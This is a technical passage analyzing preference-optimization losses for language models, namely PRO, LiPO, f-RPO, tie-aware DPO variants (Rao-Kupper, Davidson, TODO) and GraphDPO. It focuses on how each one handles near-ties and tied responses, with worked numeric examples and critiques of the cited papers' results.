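The gap can also be negative if the ranking and the reward scores come from different sources. If people prefer the first of two responses but the reward model scores the second higher, the formula trains the language model toward the reward model's order.

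### The temperature in a longer list

The four-response example is more complicated because the temperature applies to each score separately. In the first stage, it multiplies A's score by 3.0, B's by 0.1, C's by 1.5 and D's by 3.0. The table shows the resulting pushes.

| Response | Picking A | Picking B | Picking C | Net push | Net push without temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.90 | | | +2.90 | +0.74 |
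| B | −0.08 | +2.25 | | +2.16 | +0.31 |
| C | −0.19 | −0.93 | +0.78 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.06 | −0.32 | −0.78 | −1.16 | −1.05 |

The temperature shrinks the first-stage push down on B from 0.29 to 0.08, as intended. Over the first two stages, A's upward push is 1.3 times B's, compared with 2.4 times without the temperature. The absolute difference between the two pushes grows from 0.42 to 0.74, but the pushes on all four responses also roughly triple in total.

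Swapping the ranks of A and B tests more directly how much the forced order matters. If B scored 2.0 and A scored 1.9, A's push would fall from 2.90 to 2.30, or by about a fifth. Without the temperature, it would fall by half, so the temperature reduces the effect of the forced order but doesn't remove it.

Listing order would have some effect even in an exact tie. If A and B both scored 2.0 and the implementation multiplied by the gap, A would get a push of 2.91 when listed first and 2.45 when listed second.

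The penalties on the lower responses don't follow the intended pattern. D is the worst response in the list, but it gets the smallest push down in the first stage. This happens because log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying D's by a large gap makes it more negative and shrinks D's share of the total. Other things equal, the push down on a response with a mean log-probability of −1.25 is strongest at a gap of 0.8 and weakens beyond that. D still gets a strong push down overall, mostly from the last stage, where only C and D remain.

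The temperature also makes the loss depend on the mean log-probabilities themselves, not only on the differences between them. Raising all four by 0.1 lowers the loss from 5.62 to 5.27 with the temperature, but changes nothing without it. This happens because the top response in every stage has the largest multiplier, so the upward push on it is at least as large as the downward pushes on the others combined, and usually larger. In lists of three or more, the loss therefore tends to raise the probabilities of the listed responses overall, as an SFT term does for the best one.

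### The ablation

Song and colleagues removed the temperature and the SFT term from PRO, separately and together, and measured the average reward on the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Training lists | Full PRO | No temperature | No SFT term | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dataset responses | 55.35 | 55.04 | 53.25 | 46.17 |
| With a third from Alpaca | 58.72 | 58.40 | 59.71 | 32.33 |
| With a third from ChatGPT | 67.97 | 68.40 | 67.84 | 43.16 |

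Removing only the temperature lowered the reward by about 0.3 in two settings and raised it by 0.43 in the third. Without error margins, differences this small do not show that the temperature helps when the SFT term is present.

Removing the temperature from a loss that already lacked the SFT term lowered the reward by 7 points with two responses, by 27 when Alpaca supplied a third response, and by 25 when ChatGPT supplied it. BLEU also fell, from 18.29 to 2.05 in the Alpaca setting and from 21.84 to 6.25 in the ChatGPT setting.

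Song and colleagues argue that the temperature marks some lower-ranked responses as neutral, so the loss does not penalize them too much. They think the SFT term has a similar effect, because it gives more weight to the best response.

The upward push on probabilities may also explain the drops. A loss that depends only on differences can fall while every response becomes less probable, which may have ruined the text. The temperature counteracts this with three responses but not with two, because both responses then have the same temperature and the loss still depends only on their difference. This explanation fits the much smaller drop in the two-response setting, though the experiment did not test it. If this explanation is right, the large drops are little evidence about near-ties, since an SFT term prevents the same failure.

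### LiPO's lambda weights

LiPO multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that depends on the quality gap, instead of rescaling the scores. Liu and colleagues developed it because most alignment losses ignore the size of the gaps. A list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 has the same order as a list with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so a loss that uses only ranks treats them alike.

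The best-performing version, LiPO-λ, borrows its weights from research on search engines:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|G_i-G_j\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the response's log-probability relative to a reference model, multiplied by a constant as in DPO. The label $\psi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$ is called the gain. The rank $\tau_i$ is the response's position in the list sorted by the model's own scores. If every weight were 1, the loss would be DPO's logistic loss summed over all pairs.

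The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search quality that divides each result's gain by a discount that grows with its rank, then adds up the results. $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped ranks. Mistakes near the top of the model's ranking therefore count for more. Two responses with equal labels have equal gains, so the weight is zero and an exact tie has no effect, while a near-tie has little.

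A pairwise judge compares every response with every other, and each response's label is its average probability of winning, including a comparison with itself. In the example, the Bradley-Terry probabilities give labels of 0.699 for A, 0.681 for B, 0.424 for C and 0.196 for D. Suppose the model's scores rank the responses B, A, D, C, as its probabilities do. The weights are then as follows.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in rank discount | Weight | Share of total | Share with labels from ranks only |
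|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.020 | 0.53 | 0.010 | 1.4% | 15.6% |
| A, C | 0.281 | 0.29 | 0.081 | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| A, D | 0.478 | 0.19 | 0.090 | 12.1% | 14.1% |
| B, C | 0.261 | 0.82 | 0.215 | 28.7% | 20.2% |
| B, D | 0.458 | 0.72 | 0.331 | 44.3% | 32.6% |
| C, D | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The near-tie gets 1.4 percent of the total weight, although it is at the top of the model's ranking, where a swap has a large effect on DCG. It would get 16.7 percent if all pairs counted equally. C and D have a large quality gap and the model has them in the wrong order, but they get only 2.6 percent because the model ranks both at the bottom.

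The last column covers the case where only a ranking is available. Liu and colleagues then set the higher-ranked response's chance of winning to 1, which spaces the labels evenly at 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The near-tie's share rises to 15.6 percent, close to what it would be with equal weights. LiPO-λ can reduce the effect of a forced order only if the labels reflect how close the two responses are.

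As in DPO, every score is normally zero at the first step, so the implementation has to break the ties arbitrarily to assign ranks.

### How LiPO compared with other losses

Liu and colleagues compared the losses on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of the Helpful and Harmless data. A T5 model with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt, and a judge model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair. The judge's choices matched human choices on 73.23 percent of summary pairs and 69.75 percent of dialogue pairs.

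The table shows how often the trained model's output beat the SFT target. In the columns labeled "judge", the same judge that labeled the training data graded the results. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also graded them.

| Loss | Summaries, judge | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, judge | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
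| Plackett-Luce | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

LiPO-λ came first in every column. Its lead on dialogue is fairly clear, since it scored 3.1 points above the logistic loss in the PaLM 2 evaluation, and the 95 percent confidence intervals were about one point either way. On summaries, its lead over the next best loss in the PaLM 2 evaluation was only 1.1 points, and the intervals overlapped.

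The paper labels the Plackett-Luce row "PRO", but the loss in that row has no temperature and scores responses relative to a reference model. The comparison therefore does not show whether lambda weights work better than PRO's temperature.

Liu and colleagues also tested a squared-error loss that trains each response's score to match its label. It uses the same labels as LiPO-λ but does not compare responses, and it did much worse, with 39.94 percent on summaries and 21.97 percent on dialogue according to PaLM 2. The labels were more useful for weighting comparisons than as direct targets for the scores.

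Human raters saw one response from each of three models and chose the best. On summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40 percent of the time, the logistic loss 19 percent and the Plackett-Luce loss 16 percent. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ 27 percent of the time and each of the other two 20 percent. When the summary test was repeated with an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ's lead over the logistic loss was only two points, 27 percent to 25.

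In a separate test, the team tried three simpler weights: one with a constant in place of the difference in gain, one with a constant in place of the difference in rank discount, and one that was equal for all pairs. All three gave worse results than the full weight on both datasets, so the size of the gap seems to matter. However, the gain factor both lowers the weight of near-ties and raises the weight of very clear pairs, and the test does not show which of these changes helped.

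On summaries, LiPO-λ was the only loss that improved consistently as lists grew longer. Longer lists contain more near-ties, so this result also fits the idea that near-ties limit the other losses. The rank discount could explain it equally well, since it moves weight away from the crowded middle of the list.

A final experiment used lists of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, which people had ranked but not scored. LiPO-λ won 27.10 percent of the time, the logistic loss 25.48 percent and the Plackett-Luce loss 23.54 percent. Because the rankings contained no information about the size of the quality gaps, those gaps cannot explain the result. The validation set also had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over the logistic loss amounts to two or three prompts.

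Labeling eight responses takes 64 calls to the judge, counting both orders of each pair and the self-comparisons, while a reward model needs only eight calls.

### Margins that grow with the gap

The quality gap can also determine how far training should separate two responses. BRIO's margin depends only on rank, so it requires the same lead for A over B as for C over D, even though the reward gap between C and D is 15 times as large.

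A margin equal to the reward gap would fit the example better. SLiC's hinge loss would then require A to be about 1.1 times as probable as B, instead of the 2.7 times required by the constant margin of 1. The near-tie would add 2.1 to the loss, and C and D would add 2.5, so the near-tie's share would fall from 60 to 46 percent.

That share is still large because the model currently favors B. The smaller margin only makes the push on the near-tie stop sooner, and until then the push is as strong as before. In the original SLiC experiments, a margin that grew with the quality gap did slightly worse than a constant one, so there is little evidence that this change improves the trained model.

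DPO with an offset applies the idea to the logistic loss. It subtracts a quantity $m$, which grows with the reward gap, from the policy's lead:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(d-m(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

Here $d$ is DPO's implicit reward for the better response minus that for the worse one, including the factor $\beta$. At the first step $d$ is zero, so the gradient weight is $\beta\sigma(m)$.

The effect on a near-tie depends heavily on $m$. If the offset equals the gap, the push is 0.52 for A and B and 0.95 for A and D. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at 0.50, so this offset strengthens the clear pairs but does not weaken the near-tie. If the offset is the logarithm of the gap, it is negative for gaps below 1. The push is then 0.09 for A and B and 0.75 for A and D, and the near-tie's share of the total over all six pairs falls from 17 percent under ordinary DPO to 3 percent.

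### Weights chosen for pairs of ranks

A method from October 2026 lets the developer decide which ranks to compare and how much each comparison counts. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* calls it f-RPO. The developer first chooses weights $\rho(i)$ for how often the response at rank $i$ serves as the preferred one. A second set of weights, $q(j\mid i)$, determines how often a response at a lower rank $j$ serves as its alternative. One version of the loss, based on a measure called total variation, is

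$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\rho(i)\Big[-\sigma(s_i)+\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}q(j\mid i)\,\sigma(s_j)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is again the log-probability relative to a reference model, multiplied by a constant. The first term makes the preferred response more probable and the second makes its alternatives less probable.

The experiments set $\rho(i)$ proportional to the number of responses below rank $i$, and $q(j\mid i)$ proportional to the distance between the two ranks. With four responses ranked A to D, the comparison of A and B gets 8 percent of the weight, C and D get 17 percent, and A and D get 25 percent. The near-tie between A and B gets the least weight only because it is at the top of the list. A near-tie between C and D would get twice as much. At the first step, the loss still pushes A up twice as strongly as B.

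The weights can also represent a known tie. Setting $q(2\mid 1)$ to zero removes the comparison between A and B, and making $\rho(1)$ and $\rho(2)$ equal gives both the same initial push. This choice still meets the paper's condition for preserving the order of quality, which is that higher ranks serve as the preferred response relatively more often than lower ranks. The weights can differ from prompt to prompt, so a developer could set them according to the reward gaps, but the experiments used the same rank-based weights throughout.

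The researchers also avoided near-ties. They collected five responses to each of 3,854 prompts, using models of clearly different ability, and scored the responses with a reward model. Of these lists, 11.52 percent contained an exact tie, because the reward model computed its scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. This format can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, where many of the scores fell. The researchers kept the 2,279 lists in which consecutively ranked responses differed by at least 0.5.

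On these lists, f-RPO did better than the Plackett-Luce version of DPO in most tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the total-variation version of f-RPO beat the untrained base model in 81 percent of comparisons, compared with 57 percent for the Plackett-Luce version of DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 55 and 49 percent.

After f-RPO training with total variation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the full ranking more closely than after Plackett-Luce training, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.486 compared with 0.453. But it gave the best response the highest probability in 28.4 percent of lists, compared with 30.5 percent after Plackett-Luce training and 29.3 percent before training. Since f-RPO changes both the weights and the form of the loss, these results do not isolate the effect of the weights. They also can't show how the method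 handles near-ties.

### Errors in the gap and its arbitrary scale

PRO's temperature, LiPO's labels, and gap-based margins all rely on the scorer that produced the ranking. If the scorer puts two responses in the wrong order, its estimate of the gap between them is wrong too.

Suppose, as in the earlier noise calculation, that each reward score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two responses with a true gap of 0.1 will then have an average absolute measured gap of 0.57. The measured gap will exceed 1 in about 16 percent of cases, and in more than a third of those the worse response will score higher. For a pair with a true gap of 1.5, the average is 1.51. The clear pair should count 15 times as much as the near-tie, but with these errors it counts only 2.6 times as much on average.

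Consistent bias can be worse. The length bias of 0.3 from the earlier example turns A's lead of 0.1 into a lead of 0.2 for B. A loss that weights pairs by the gap then trains the model on the wrong order, with twice the weight it would have given the right one.

The size of a gap also depends on the reward model. In the f-RPO data, the best and worst responses to a prompt differed by a median of 17.93 points, compared with 3.0 in the four-response example. Multiplying the example's scores by 6 would produce a similar range and keep the same ranking, but it would raise PRO's push on A from 2.90 to about 18 while leaving the push from the SFT term unchanged. A developer who changes the reward model may have to rescale the new model's scores or adjust the SFT weight again.

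LiPO is less sensitive to scale because its labels always lie between 0 and 1. If the scores were six times as large, the near-tie's share of the weight would rise from 1.4 to 4.6 percent. But the labels still depend on how confident the judge is. If the judge gives every winner a probability near 1, the labels are almost the same as those from a bare ranking, and the near-tie regains nearly all of its weight.

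## Letting responses be tied

Losses that weight pairs by their quality gap still start from a strict order. A developer can instead record two responses as tied. Training can then either treat the tie as a third outcome with its own probability or skip the comparison between the tied responses.

### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley-Terry model can be derived by imagining a judge who perceives the difference between two reward scores, $d=r_1-r_2$, plus a random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the judge prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(d)$. In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper argued that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference. They added a threshold $\alpha$. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds $\alpha$ in one direction or the other, and otherwise calls a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues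 (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the resulting probabilities in a form that suits DPO:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_1\sim y_2)=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The third expression equals 1 minus the other two. If $\alpha$ is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

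Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a win against a loss are $e^d$, and Davidson wanted to keep them that way when ties are possible. The Rao-Kupper model changes them. With $\alpha=0.5$, it raises the odds of A beating D in the four-response example from 20 to about 32. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

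$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},\qquad P(y_1\sim y_2)=\frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The table uses $\alpha=0.5$ for Rao-Kupper and sets Davidson's $\nu$ to 0.324, so that equally good responses tie equally often in both models.

| Pair | Reward gap | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
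| A, B | 0.1 | 40% | 24% | 35% | 24% |
| C, D | 1.5 | 73% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| A, D | 3.0 | 92% | 5% | 3% | 12% |

The two models agree on the near-tie, but Davidson's ties become rare more slowly as the gap grows.

The threshold $\alpha$ applies to the difference the judge perceives, which includes error, rather than to the reward gap itself. With $\alpha=0.5$, even two equally good responses tie only 24 percent of the time. A tie becomes the most likely verdict on equally good responses only when $\alpha$ exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

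### What a tied pair does to the gradient

To use either model in DPO, the developer replaces $d$ with the difference between the two implicit rewards, $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of its label. In the Rao-Kupper version, the push on the first response relative to the second is, apart from a factor of $\beta$,

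$$\text{first response better: }\ \sigma(\alpha-d),\qquad\qquad \text{tied: }\ \sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d)$$

On a pair with a winner, this is DPO with a constant offset of $\alpha$. On a tied pair, the push is always against whichever response is ahead. The table gives the pushes with the same settings as before.

| Current lead of the first response | First better, DPO | First better, Rao-Kupper | Tied, Rao-Kupper | Tied, Davidson |
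|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.89 | −0.40 |

At the first step every lead is zero, so a tied pair has no effect. Later, when training on other pairs has started to separate the two responses, the tied pair slows their separation. If all six pairs of the four-response example are in the data and A and B are labeled as tied, the first-step pushes are 1.24 on both A and B, −0.62 on C and −1.87 on D.

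A tie in this sense keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities where the reference model had it, rather than making them equally probable. If the reference model makes B 7.4 times as probable as A, the tie label keeps B 7.4 times as probable. Labeling a near-tie as an exact tie loses a small correction. Under Bradley-Terry, with a true gap of 0.1 in A's favor and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO policy would reduce the ratio by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.1}\approx 2.7$.

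Ordinary DPO also pulls tied responses together if the data contain many of them with randomly chosen winners. At a lead of 1, the average push is −0.23, slightly stronger than Davidson's. But each pair pushes in a random direction, so the model has to average out a lot of noise to get the same information.

### Ties in translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested both models in DPO, under the names DPO-RK and DPO-D. For Chinese-to-English translation, BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 32 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, scored them against a human reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The team built a smaller French-to-English dataset the same way, so half the pairs in both datasets were ties.

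The third dataset contained human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, but no tie labels. The team first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on all the comparisons with DPO. Then, for each post, they labeled the pair of summaries with the closest implicit rewards as tied. These ties made up 15.3 percent of the pairs.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation as the winner, worsened its results on all three tasks. It also kept the models closer to the reference model in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the tied pairs included, DPO-RK and DPO-D produced translations and summaries about as good as those from DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model than that model did.

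The clearest effect was on new translation pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the better response's implicit reward minus the other response's, for models trained with $\beta=0.1$.

| Training | Lead on clear pairs | Lead on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
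| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs only, DPO had an average lead near zero on tied pairs, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. The model assigned most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. A model trained without close pairs therefore still applies what it learned from clear pairs to close ones, often with great confidence. When the team used the implicit rewards to classify pairs with the Rao-Kupper model, this version of DPO recognized 33.1 percent of the ties, compared with 71.7 percent for DPO-RK. For clear pairs, DPO recognized 87.1 percent and DPO-RK 74.5 percent.

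The experiment gives only limited evidence about quality. The translation task used BLEURT both to define ties and to grade the results. DPO-RK also changes DPO in two ways at once, by using tied pairs and by adding an offset of 1.10 to the clear pairs.

### TODO

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) independently put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, both already fine-tuned on conversations, on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall score, as it had in 17 percent of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs. They varied the share of ties from 0 to 30 percent across training sets of the same size, so tied pairs replaced clear ones, whereas Chen and colleagues had added tied pairs to the clear ones.

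The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before this training, Mistral scored 69.33 and Llama 3 scored 71.06.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

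TODO leads in every row, but ties explain little of the lead. Its largest advantage, 4.8 points on Mistral, comes with the training set that has no ties, where TODO is DPO with a constant offset. Adding ties to TODO's training data improved Mistral by at most 0.15 points and Llama 3 by at most 0.10. The best Llama 3 result is 0.07 points above the model's score before training.

Ties did not always hurt ordinary DPO here. On Mistral, a 10 percent share of ties raised DPO's average score by 4.3 points, and a 30 percent share lowered it by 0.7. The DPO run with no ties may have been unusually bad, since it scored three points below the starting model.

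The team also measured how often each method's implicit rewards identified the better response in 1,500 new pairs. This comparison included Chatarena, a set of human votes in 96 languages. Ties made up 17 percent of its training pairs.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% | 77.47% | 76.33% |
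| TODO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |
| TODO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 77.33% | 76.87% | 77.53% | 77.87% |

DPO lost 1.4 points on UltraFeedback and 1.1 on Chatarena when the data included ties. TODO lost less on UltraFeedback and gained on Chatarena. But with 1,500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, but its figures for TODO in the comparison with other methods are identical to those from its $\alpha=0.1$ runs. Ties add 1.7 points on Chatarena when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 0.3 points when it is 0.5.

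The grades for open-ended answers were also mixed. GPT-4 Turbo gave TODO higher MT-Bench scores than DPO at every share of ties tested. When GPT-4o graded the Mistral models, TODO scored 5.96 to DPO's 5.55 with 20 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs tied, but DPO scored 5.94 to TODO's 5.85 with no ties.

### Reward models trained with ties

A reward model can also learn from tie labels, and ranking losses often get their lists from such a model. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when people perceive ties but have to pick a winner. They assume that perception follows the Rao-Kupper model and that people choose at random when they see a tie. The first response then wins with probability $P(y_1\succ y_2)+\tfrac12P(y_1\sim y_2)$. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices learns a gap $\hat d$ that is closer to zero than the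 true gap $d$:

$$\hat d=d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}},\qquad \theta=e^{\alpha}$$

The error is at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ this limit is 0.12, and a true gap of 3.0 becomes 2.89. With $\theta=5$, the value that worked best in the experiments, a gap of 3.0 becomes 2.15, 1.5 becomes 0.92, and 0.1 becomes 0.06.

Under these assumptions, forced choices shrink every gap in the reward model's scores but keep the order intact, so they do not make the model exaggerate near-ties. This holds only if ties are broken at random, which would not be the case if there were a bias toward longer responses.

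Liu and colleagues propose a correction for datasets that contain no ties. It computes the true gap that would correspond to the model's current estimate, then uses this larger gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the correction raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model trained with DPO from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, corrected DPO beat ordinary DPO in 55.8 percent of comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7 percent of those judged by Qwen2, excluding ties.

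The theory does not explain these gains, because the correction as printed moves the fitted gap away from the true one. The Bradley-Terry loss fits its input to the observed choices, so if that input is an enlarged version of the model's gap, the model's gap ends up smaller. With $\theta=5$ and a true gap of 1.5, the fitted gap would fall from 0.92 to 0.53.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues labeled ties by asking Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two responses in each pair were equally good, then trained models on mixtures of tied and clear pairs. TDPO, the version with a Rao-Kupper tie term, did better against DPO as the share of ties rose, and it won clearly when all the pairs were ties. That last result reflects DPO's behavior more than any learning from ties. If training starts from the reference model, tied pairs alone produce no gradient, so TDPO leaves the model essentially unchanged.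 DPO apparently made the model worse by training it on arbitrary winners.

### GraphDPO

GraphDPO, the method that *Beyond Pairs* introduces, leaves tied responses uncompared. It sorts the responses to a prompt into classes of equal quality and contrasts each response only with those in strictly worse classes. For response $i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in W(i)}e^{s_j}}$$

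where $s_i$ is DPO's implicit reward and $W(i)$ contains every response in a worse class. The total loss is the average of $\ell_i$ over all responses that have something worse to beat. The "graph" in the name has an arrow from each response to every response it beats.

On a strict ranking, every response is alone in its class, and the formula gives the Plackett-Luce loss divided by the number of terms. Ties change the comparison sets. In the example, PRO compares A with B, C and D. If A and B are tied, GraphDPO compares each of them with only C and D. The table shows the pushes before averaging. It uses the four mean log-probabilities as the scores in both methods and omits PRO's temperature.

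| Response | PRO, A ranked above B | GraphDPO, A and B tied |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.74 | +0.63 |
| B | +0.31 | +0.60 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| D | −1.05 | −1.14 |

A still gets a slightly stronger push than B because it is slightly less probable under the current model. The ranking doesn't contribute to this difference, so swapping the reward scores of A and B would not change it.

The Rao-Kupper loss treats a tie as evidence that two responses are equally good and pulls their scores together. GraphDPO neither pulls the scores of tied responses together nor pushes them apart, so other comparisons can still separate them. GraphDPO therefore also suits responses that are hard to compare, such as two programs that pass the same number of tests but not the same ones.

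### Results on mathematics and programming

*Beyond Pairs* tested GraphDPO with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which generated eight new responses to each prompt during training. The tasks were school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and programming exercises (APPS). In mathematics, an answer was right or wrong, so there were at most two classes. In programming, the share of tests passed determined the class. In one case, two programs passed every test, three passed 60 percent and three passed none. GraphDPO compares 21 of the 28 pairs and skips the seven that are tied.

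One version of the method also adds a known correct solution to each list as the top response.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.89% | 32.80% | 44.22% |
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| PRO | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| LiPO | 89.65% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
| SWEPO | 91.29% | 85.00% | 67.38% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |
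| GraphDPO with known solutions | 92.75% | 88.87% | 73.76% |

SWEPO contrasts a weighted group of better responses with a group of worse ones. The other ranking methods did not have known solutions, so the fair comparison is with the version of GraphDPO that also lacks them. That version leads the best alternative by 1.1 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on MATH-500 (ten problems) and 4.0 on APPS.

No experiment changes only the treatment of ties, but the comparison with PRO comes close. The paper describes its version of PRO as GraphDPO without the classes and the known solutions. Apart from the averaging, which gives some lists more weight than others, the two losses differ only when a list contains ties.

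The clearest comparison of PRO and GraphDPO is on GSM8K with two responses per prompt. Both methods use the same logistic loss when one response is right and the other is wrong. If both responses are right or both are wrong, PRO forces an order, while GraphDPO skips the pair. GraphDPO reached 88.8 percent accuracy and PRO 86.7, a difference of 2.1 points, or about 27 of the 1,319 questions. GraphDPO's lead grew to 3.7 points with four responses and stayed there with eight.

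These figures come from a single training run per setting, so they are only suggestive. The size of the effect is plausible. If a model answers 81 percent of the questions correctly and its attempts at each question are independent, two attempts would be both right or both wrong on at least 69 percent of prompts. Most of PRO's comparisons therefore forced a ranking on tied answers, yet this lowered its score by only two points. Gao and colleagues likewise found that training tolerates many random errors.

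The comparison with LiPO is harder to interpret. The paper says that LiPO, like PRO, trains on arbitrary orders among tied responses. But LiPO gives zero weight to pairs of responses with equal labels. If the experiments used correctness as the label, LiPO already ignored the ties, and GraphDPO's lead must have another cause. If they used labels from a forced ranking, they did not test LiPO under the conditions it was designed for.

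The paper attributes GraphDPO's advantage on APPS to the larger number of classes. It reports improvements over the starting model of 16.8 points on prompts with two classes, 25.9 with three, and 36.2 with four or more. The last group has only 13 prompts, and the first must also include prompts with one class, because more than half of the 400 prompts had only one. On those prompts, all eight programs pass the same share of tests, so GraphDPO has nothing to train on. The improvement may simply be larger on prompts with varied results because a model has most room to improve on them.

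### Where to set the threshold

*Beyond Pairs* tested only scores with a few possible values. With a reward model's decimal scores, GraphDPO would put almost every response in its own class and so go back to enforcing a full ranking. A developer who uses such scores has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

The Rao-Kupper model requires a second choice, the value of $\alpha$, which determines how common ties are assumed to be during training. The 2024 experiments made both choices in different ways.

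| Experiment | What counted as a tie | Main value of $\alpha$ | Expected ties between equal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Closest pair for each prompt | 1.10 | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Equal GPT-4 scores or a human tie vote | 0.50 | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues | A language model's verdict of "equally good" | 1.61 | 67% |

None of these values comes from a measurement of how precisely the judge can tell responses apart. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time. Guo and colleagues limited the initial loss to 1.0 on clear pairs and 1.5 on tied pairs, which leaves only values between about 0.45 and 0.54.

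Ties are most common between equal responses, so if a share $s$ of all pairs are ties, $\alpha$ must be at least $\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$. This lower bound is 0.34 for UltraFeedback, where 17 percent of pairs are ties, and 0.61 for a collection of Chatbot Arena votes, where 29.4 percent are. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 5 percent of pairs would be ties, yet TODO performed about as well with 0.1 as with 0.5. This suggests that in TODO $\alpha$ acted more as an offset than as an accurate description of ties.

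Large values can make training fail. TODO diverged in three of four settings with $\alpha=1.2$, and in one with 0.8. Chen and colleagues used 1.10 successfully, perhaps because their $\beta$ was larger, between 0.1 and 1.0 in the reported translation results, compared with 0.01 in TODO. A lead of 1.1 in implicit reward requires the log-probabilities to shift by 11 relative to the reference model when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by 110 when it is 0.01.

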